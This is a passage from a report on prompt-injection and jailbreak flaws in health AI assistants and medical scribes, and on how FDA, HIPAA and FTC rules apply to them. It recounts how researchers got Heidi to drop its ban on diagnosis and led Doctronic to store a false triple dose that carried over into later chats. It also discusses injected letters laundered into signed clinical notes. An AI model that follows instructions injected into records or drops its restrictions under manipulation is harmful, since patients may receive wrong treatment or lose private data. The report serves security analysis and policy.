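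The reply is convincing about OxyContin. If the exclusion works as Pavelle described, it is a fixed rule outside the model, and no text can override it. The reply is less conclusive about the medications the system is allowed to renew. For those, safety depends on how well the protocol checks catch a wrong dose, and neither side has published a test of that.

Mindgard reported the flaws on 23 January, and an employee passed the details to an internal team. The support system closed the ticket two days later. Mindgard replied that the problem remained and that it intended to publish, but the system closed the ticket again. When Axios covered the findings in March, the researchers said the flaws were still there.

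### Heidi and a disagreement about what counts as a flaw

About 1,250 doctors and other frontline staff in New Zealand's emergency departments use Heidi, an Australian-made scribe. Heidi is instructed not to suggest a diagnosis. Using only typed messages, Mindgard got it to drop that restriction and give a diagnostic assessment of an invented patient. It also produced dangerous material unrelated to medicine.

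Heidi first replied that it did not engage with unsolicited vulnerability reports, but its security team asked for the details later that day. After receiving them, Heidi said its new safeguards already blocked the attack and gave Mindgard access to a test system. On 1 March, Mindgard confirmed that the original problems were gone.

Green, in *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*, reports that Seb Welsh, Heidi's head of security, called Mindgard's post "an overclaim". Welsh compared the jailbreak to prompting any general-purpose chatbot for forbidden content, because the user has to manipulate the tool on purpose and then choose to act on the answer. Health New Zealand called it a minor issue that stayed within an isolated test session. Heidi and Health New Zealand both said that no patient data was exposed. Australian media reported that the country's medicines regulator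 was reviewing the tool.

Welsh is right that this test put no third party's data at risk. Mindgard's more persuasive concern is that a tired doctor may trust a diagnosis from a hospital-approved tool more than one from a public chatbot, though the doctor would have to break the tool's rules first.

Mindgard's attack did not use a scribe's other inputs, the transcript of the patient's words and earlier clinical documents, which matter more for indirect injection. Its result gives some reason to doubt that the scribe's instructions alone would have blocked an attack through those sources, but such an attack would have carried less authority than the user's own messages.

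### What the disclosures can establish

Each report is evidence that a particular version of a product had a flaw on a particular date. The reports cannot establish how common such flaws are, because researchers choose which products to test and publish when they find a flaw, and there is no count of the products that withstood the same testing.

HiddenLayer, Mindgard and PromptArmor sell AI security, so they benefit when readers conclude that AI products are easy to break. The affected companies have the opposite incentive. The most reliable facts are those both sides accept, such as that the Heidi flaw existed and was fixed. They disagree about how important the flaw was, which is a matter of judgement that further testing of that version would not settle.

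Similar flaws in the products of companies much larger and richer than a health start-up are better evidence of a general problem. *Prompt injection attacks* (Armitage, 2025), a general practitioner's article about AI agents in healthcare, discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could trigger by sending an email. Microsoft fixed it and said that no customers were affected. Willison records later disclosures about Anthropic's Claude Cowork in January 2026 and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in May. In each case, the assistant read outside text while it had access to private data and a way to send that data out.

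None of the four health-related reports identifies a patient who came to harm. This is only partly reassuring, because data can leave through an ordinary web request, and wrong advice caused by an injection leaves no trace that distinguishes it from the model's own mistake. To detect either, a hospital would also need to know which assistants its staff use. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health industry leaders in which 72% said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. The survey was conducted for Imprivata, which also sells security products, so the figure needs the same caution as the disclosures.

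Health data has already leaked through an AI assistant without any attacker. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in which a meeting assistant joined a call between doctors at an Ontario hospital because it was still on a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked there. The assistant was working normally but with an outdated list of recipients. A detector for injected text would have found nothing, but a check on who may receive the data would have helped as much as it would against an injection.

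### How an AI-written note carries text to the next system

The Doctronic test also showed that injected text can affect later conversations. According to Mindgard, the chatbot's summary went to the doctor, but Doctronic also stored it and added it, as medical history, to the model's instructions in the patient's later chats. In a new conversation, the chatbot treated the triple dose as established, although nobody had repeated the false regulatory news. Deleting the first chat would not have removed the stored summary.

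The false claim gained authority when the system copied it from a user's message into a clinical note. In MedMisBench, false claims misled models far more often when they appeared to come from an authority than when they appeared to come from the patient. Those results cannot predict how Doctronic's model would behave, but they suggest that rewriting a patient's claim as a clinical note could make the next model much more likely to accept it.

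Rewriting injected text as a note can also remove the signs of an attack. The original text may contain an instruction to the model, which a detector has a fair chance of finding, but the rewritten note contains only a drug, a dose and a reason, like many legitimate notes. A detector that screens records before the next assistant reads them would probably miss it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same problem, boundary laundering, between CaMeL agents within a single task, but in a medical record it can last for years.

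An indirect injection into a scribe could start such a chain. In a hypothetical case, a clinician imports a letter containing a false statement that the patient tolerates hard exercise. The scribe includes the statement in its draft visit note, which the clinician skims and signs. The hospital then sends the note to the patient's consumer assistant, where it carries the clinician's name. This case combines a channel that HiddenLayer reported with a result that others have measured in experiments. HiddenLayer did not demonstrate this kind of false clinical content.

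The clinician's review is the main protection in that chain, and it works best against statements that look wrong. Once the statement is in a signed note, ordinary copying can spread it to later notes. HL7's label for AI-written records would not show the next system that the model had read a malicious letter.

ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced health data, which partly protects against carrying text from that data into later conversations. But it can create memories from conversations that use the data, so a false statement in a letter could be repeated in an answer and then saved as a memory. Whether this happens would depend on what the user says next and on how ChatGPT selects memories, which the help page does not explain in detail.

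If the user in the running example discovers the malicious passage in the imported letter and disconnects the hospital, OpenAI deletes the synced records within 30 days. But anything ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. The user would also have to check the saved memories and the medication list, where the passage may have left a short, plausible entry that doesn't mention the letter.

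## What the FDA and other US rules require

Before selling a medical device in the United States, a manufacturer often has to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence about the device, including its security. This applies to a health assistant only if it counts as a device, and many do not. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI, the kind that writes text. It has given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review, to a few generative tools, including ones that interpret chest X-rays and draft radiology reports. So no company has yet won authorisation for an assistant like those in the earlier sections, and the FDA has not had to decide in public how its general rules apply to one.

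### Legal duties and recommendations

Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. Its text, the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, covers any "cyber device". This is a device that includes software the company has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. An assistant that fetches medical records would easily qualify, provided it is a device in the first place. A company that submits one for review has three main duties:

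- It must submit a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale. The plan has to include coordinated disclosure, the process by which outside researchers report a flaw and the company arranges a fix and publication.
- It must maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security, and it must issue updates. Known unacceptable vulnerabilities need fixes on a regular cycle, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks need them as soon as possible.
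- It must provide a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February to replace a June 2025 version, gives advice on meeting these duties. The word "should" in it marks a recommendation, and a company may satisfy the law in another way. A separate, binding regulation on quality management, which took effect on 2 February, requires manufacturers to manage risk and validate their software but leaves them some choice about how.

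The recommendations still matter because the FDA can reject a product if the evidence for it is inadequate. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption to withstand a newly identified threat. If the manufacturer could not supply adequate data, the FDA would probably find that the software was not equivalent to the product already on the market, so it could not be sold through the most common route.

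| Item | Status | What a reviewer could ask about imported records |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Recommended | Does it assume that a stranger may have written part of a record? |
| Security risk assessment | Recommended, though some form of risk management is compulsory | What could the assistant do if an injection succeeded? |
| Architecture views | Recommended | Which tools can the model call after it has read a letter? |
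| Software bill of materials | Required for cyber devices | Which model answers, and which one takes over if a safeguard triggers? |
| Security testing | Recommended | Did the testers adjust their attacks to the defences? |
| Vulnerability and disclosure plan | Required for cyber devices | Who handles a report that a letter changed the assistant's advice? |
| Updates and patches | Required for cyber devices | What happens if retraining reduces a weakness but does not remove it? |

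The questions in the last column and the applications to health assistants below are inferences from the FDA's general wording. The guidance contains nothing specific to prompt injection, although the FDA says its security objectives apply to devices containing AI.

### An imported letter in the security file

A threat model identifies what could go wrong across a whole system and what the manufacturer will do about it. The FDA recommends that manufacturers state its assumptions, and suggests assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. Encryption and authentication protect against that attacker, but not against malicious instructions written into a letter before it was imported. An assistant's threat model would therefore also need to assume that a stranger wrote part of the record.

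The FDA's advice on incoming data leaves the same gap as FHIR's security measures. The agency warns that cryptographic checks "do not verify data validity", and recommends also checking that outside data is well formed and, where appropriate, that values fall within safe limits. Safe limits can be set for a glucose result but not for a sentence about exercise.

The FDA recommends at least four kinds of architecture views, which are diagrams with explanations. They cover the whole system, attacks that could harm many patients, the delivery of updates, and each function where a security failure could affect safety. For every connection, the FDA suggests recording whether the path carries data, code or commands. The designer of an insulin pump can answer that, but in a health assistant, a hospital letter is data when it is sent and may act as a command once the model reads it. A reviewer could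 ask what stops the letter from adding a tool call. CaMeL's fixed program would be a good answer, unlike a warning in the prompt.

The FDA's example of harm to many patients is a set of bedside monitors that all restart at once. For an assistant, the equivalent might be a clinic's standard letter that carries the same injected passage to thousands of patients. The scribe flaw that HiddenLayer reported suggests another example, in which one imported document gives access to the vendor's stored transcripts of other people's visits.

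The bill of materials would help with the ordinary software around the model, such as that scribe's vulnerable PDF service. The FDA recommends also listing how well each supplier maintains its component and when support ends. But a language model's name and version number are little help in judging how often it follows injected text. The list also doesn't cover the clinics and patients who write the records, because records are not software.

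### When the flaw is a probability

Device makers normally assess safety by estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. For security, the FDA recommends assessing exploitability instead, meaning how feasible it is to take advantage of a flaw, because past data cannot predict whether somebody will attack.

Exploitability is close to a yes-or-no matter for many software flaws, such as a password written into the code. But the same injected text may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The measured success rate also depends heavily on the test, as Claude Opus 5's results on two benchmarks showed, so a reviewer who received only one figure could greatly overestimate or underestimate the risk.

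The FDA lets manufacturers get around this by assuming the worst case and adding appropriate controls, which suits injection well. The manufacturer would assume that the letter fully controls the model, then work out what the model could still do. If the software lets the model read only one patient's record and gives it no way to send anything out, the remaining harm is a wrong answer. The method helps less with wrong answers, because the available controls, such as checking claims against the patient's findings, also fail some of the time.

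A manufacturer could also tell users to check important answers against the original record. The FDA calls this transferring risk to the user, and considers it appropriate only when the manufacturer knows and communicates all the relevant risk information. It also wants manufacturers to consider whether the user is able to do the checking, particularly if the user is a patient. Someone who asked for a summary because they could not understand a letter would struggle to check the summary against it.

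Several of the recommended security tests also look for problems other than prompt injection. Fuzz testing checks how a program handles malformed or unexpected data, but an injected letter can be well-formed English. Scanners look for known flaws and easily guessed passwords. Penetration testing, in which people try to break in, is the closest fit. The FDA asks for details of the testers' independence and expertise, the test's scope, duration and methods, and the results. For an assistant, a reviewer would also want to know how many attempts the testers made, whether their texts included false opinions as well as orders, and whether the texts reached the model, since most did not in the benchmark that Shaw audited.

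If none of *n* independent attack attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 failed attempts, for example, the rate could still be about 1%. This limit applies only to attacks similar to those tested.

### Patches, metrics and a change of model

Section 524B relies on companies being able to fix vulnerabilities by updating their products. Some injection flaws can be fixed this way. For example, Superhuman could patch the route by which its assistant leaked emails. But nobody can patch a model's general tendency to accept claims or follow instructions in what it reads, and retraining reduces that tendency unevenly.

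Whether such a weakness counts as "unacceptable" or as an "uncontrolled risk" would depend on the product. The FDA calls a risk controlled when the remaining chance of patient harm is acceptably low, but it sets no numerical threshold. A rate that is acceptable in an assistant that explains laboratory terms might be unacceptable in one that orders drugs.

The FDA also recommends that companies track the share of known vulnerabilities they have patched and how long the patches took. A company could score perfectly on both measures by blocking each reported attack text within a day, even if reworded versions still worked. Measuring how often newly written attacks succeed against each release would be more informative.

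The guidance fits language models worst in its treatment of product changes. The FDA's examples of changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity include a change to an algorithm that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone. A company submitting such a change can supply a shorter security file. That is reasonable for a formula that calculates a dose, but replacing the model in an assistant may affect security more than any other change that year, even if every connection stays the same. GPT-6 Astra resisted PromptArmor's attacks far better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and a switch to a less resistant model would matter just as much. The FDA can still consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so a reviewer could ask for new attack tests.

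A device maker that rents its model from another company may not know that the model has changed. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the FDA has asked for advice on how manufacturers should detect changes to another company's foundation model, the general-purpose model on which a product runs. The agency is also considering a voluntary "master file", through which the model's developer could give the FDA confidential information for device makers to cite. Injection test results would be an obvious thing to include in the file.

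A predetermined change control plan could also make frequent updates easier. In the plan, a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the product. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission each time. Yoo (2025) reports that the FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in August 2025. A plan could cover retraining against new attacks, provided the new version passes both the injection tests and the clinical tests.

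### What the FDA has written about AI devices

The FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025 and has not finalized it. An FDA guidance agenda puts the final version on its B-list of lower-priority topics. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

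The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices supplements its general cybersecurity guidance, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025). The draft's examples of threats include "model evasion", in which an attacker crafts or alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. An altered scan fits that description well, but a letter that makes an assistant send a message fits it less well, because the model has misused a tool rather than misclassified an input. The draft also lists data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or altered data. In the part on risk assessment, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider information that users might misunderstand or never receive. An omitted cancer diagnosis would be a serious example of information never received.

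In August 2026, the FDA published a newer discussion paper that deals directly with generative AI, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency describes the paper as neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and the paper leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains the paper's method for rating risk along two axes. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving information, to directing a person's actions, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting on its own. The second is the consequence of relying on a wrong output. Risk rises along either axis, according to the law firm Covington (2026). In the running example, a summary of recent visits would rank low on the first axis, and an unsupervised message to the running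 partner would rank high.

An injection can make software do more than its designers intended, so rating the software's risk by its tools would be safer for security than rating it by its purpose. An assistant meant to summarise records would rate as low-risk by its purpose, but higher by its tools if it can also send messages. In a related question, the FDA has asked whether agents need extra evaluation because they act in multiple steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review.

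The paper also discusses testing products somewhat like doctors, first on standard questions and then in clinical conditions. The standard tests would cover safety behaviour as well as knowledge, so they could include altered records. After release, manufacturers might repeat the tests, have clinicians review samples of answers and watch for declining performance. Katten, another law firm, notes that this monitoring might have to extend to the underlying foundation model. Monitoring would probably detect a model that became worse for everyone, but it is poorly suited to detecting rare attacks. If one answer in 10,000 has followed instructions injected into a letter, a random sample of 100 answers has a 1% chance of including it.

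### Products outside the FDA's rules

A product is legally a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Three kinds of health assistant can fall outside this definition or the FDA's active oversight.

General wellness products encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA does not intend to apply device requirements to low-risk products of this kind, under a policy it updated in January 2026. The update loosened its limits on wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, as long as the product presents them for wellness and not for managing a disease. A training plan for a healthy runner clearly fits this category, but advice on whether someone with a heart condition can train hard probably does not. The same assistant may give both in one answer.

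Some decision support software for clinicians is also exempt. To qualify, it must not analyse medical images or signals, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently. The FDA also updated this policy in January 2026, and no longer intends to enforce device rules merely because software gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. Clinician review may not catch an injected false specialist letter, because the letter would be part of the basis for the recommendation. A consumer assistant cannot rely on this exemption, which covers only software for health professionals.

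The third group is consumer assistants whose makers say the products do not diagnose or treat, as OpenAI says of its health feature. Such a statement is evidence of the maker's intention, but it is not decisive because the FDA can also consider advertising and other claims. The boundary between medical devices and wellness products is hard to apply to a product that interprets a person's laboratory results in conversation. In November 2025, around the time of an FDA advisory meeting on AI and mental health, Mondaq described a call for a clearer framework to separate the two.

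These categories depend on a product's purpose and its risk to the user, not on who can write the text it reads. If two assistants used the same model to read the same imported letter, only the one whose maker promises a diagnosis would need a threat model.

### Privacy law covers leaks but not bad advice

The FDA generally does not treat the loss of confidential health information as a direct effect on a device's safety, so its cybersecurity guidance mostly leaves confidentiality to other laws. The best known is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. They must assess security risks and protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic records.

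HIPAA does not apply to most consumer apps. When a patient asks a hospital to send records to an app they chose, HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but usually not the app's. HIPAA would normally apply to a scribe vendor working for a clinic, so a flaw like the one HiddenLayer reported could create duties for both the vendor and its customers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers part of the gap with its Health Breach Notification Rule. A 2024 amendment made clear that the rule applies to health apps. It covers personal health records outside HIPAA that can draw information from several sources, a description that fits a connected assistant well. After a breach, the company must notify the people affected without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If 500 or more people are affected, it must notify the FTC at the same time. Breaches include unauthorised disclosures as well as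 break-ins, so an injection that sends someone's records to a stranger would probably count. The FTC can also act against companies that make deceptive claims about privacy or security.

The breach rule applies only after the company discovers a leak, and a leak through an ordinary-looking message may go unnoticed. The rule also does not apply when an injection produces bad advice or deletes a drug from a medication list, because nobody has obtained any data. If the consumer assistant is not a device, HIPAA and the FDA's security requirements do not cover those two outcomes either.

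### Arguments for and against wider FDA oversight

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) describes comments from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

One argument for wider oversight is that a false statement about hard training is equally dangerous whether or not the assistant's maker disclaims medical advice. Users also cannot judge the risk themselves, because companies publish little about how their health features perform under attack. The FDA could require those results before release, whereas the FTC mostly acts afterwards. Section 524B also addresses some of the process failures described in earlier sections. For example, Doctronic's support system closed a researcher's report twice, and section 524B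 requires a plan for handling such reports for cyber devices.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues for regulatory restraint. It supports the two-axis approach but wants the FDA to keep to the legal definition of a device, which excludes certain software functions. It warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and let other countries take the lead in medical AI. The Chamber represents device makers and model developers, which would bear much of the cost.

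There are also two security arguments against premarket review. Developers release new models every few months, and a slow review could keep users on an older model that is easier to attack. Change control plans could reduce this problem, but the FDA would still need a trustworthy test, and existing benchmarks give widely different results for the same model. A poor official test might be worse than none, because companies would train their models to pass it.

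These objections apply most strongly to making every consumer assistant pass an FDA review before release, and much less to requiring companies to accept vulnerability reports, fix serious flaws promptly and publish the results of attack tests. Section 524B already imposes the first two duties, but only on cyber devices, so extending them to assistants that are not devices would probably take an act of Congress.
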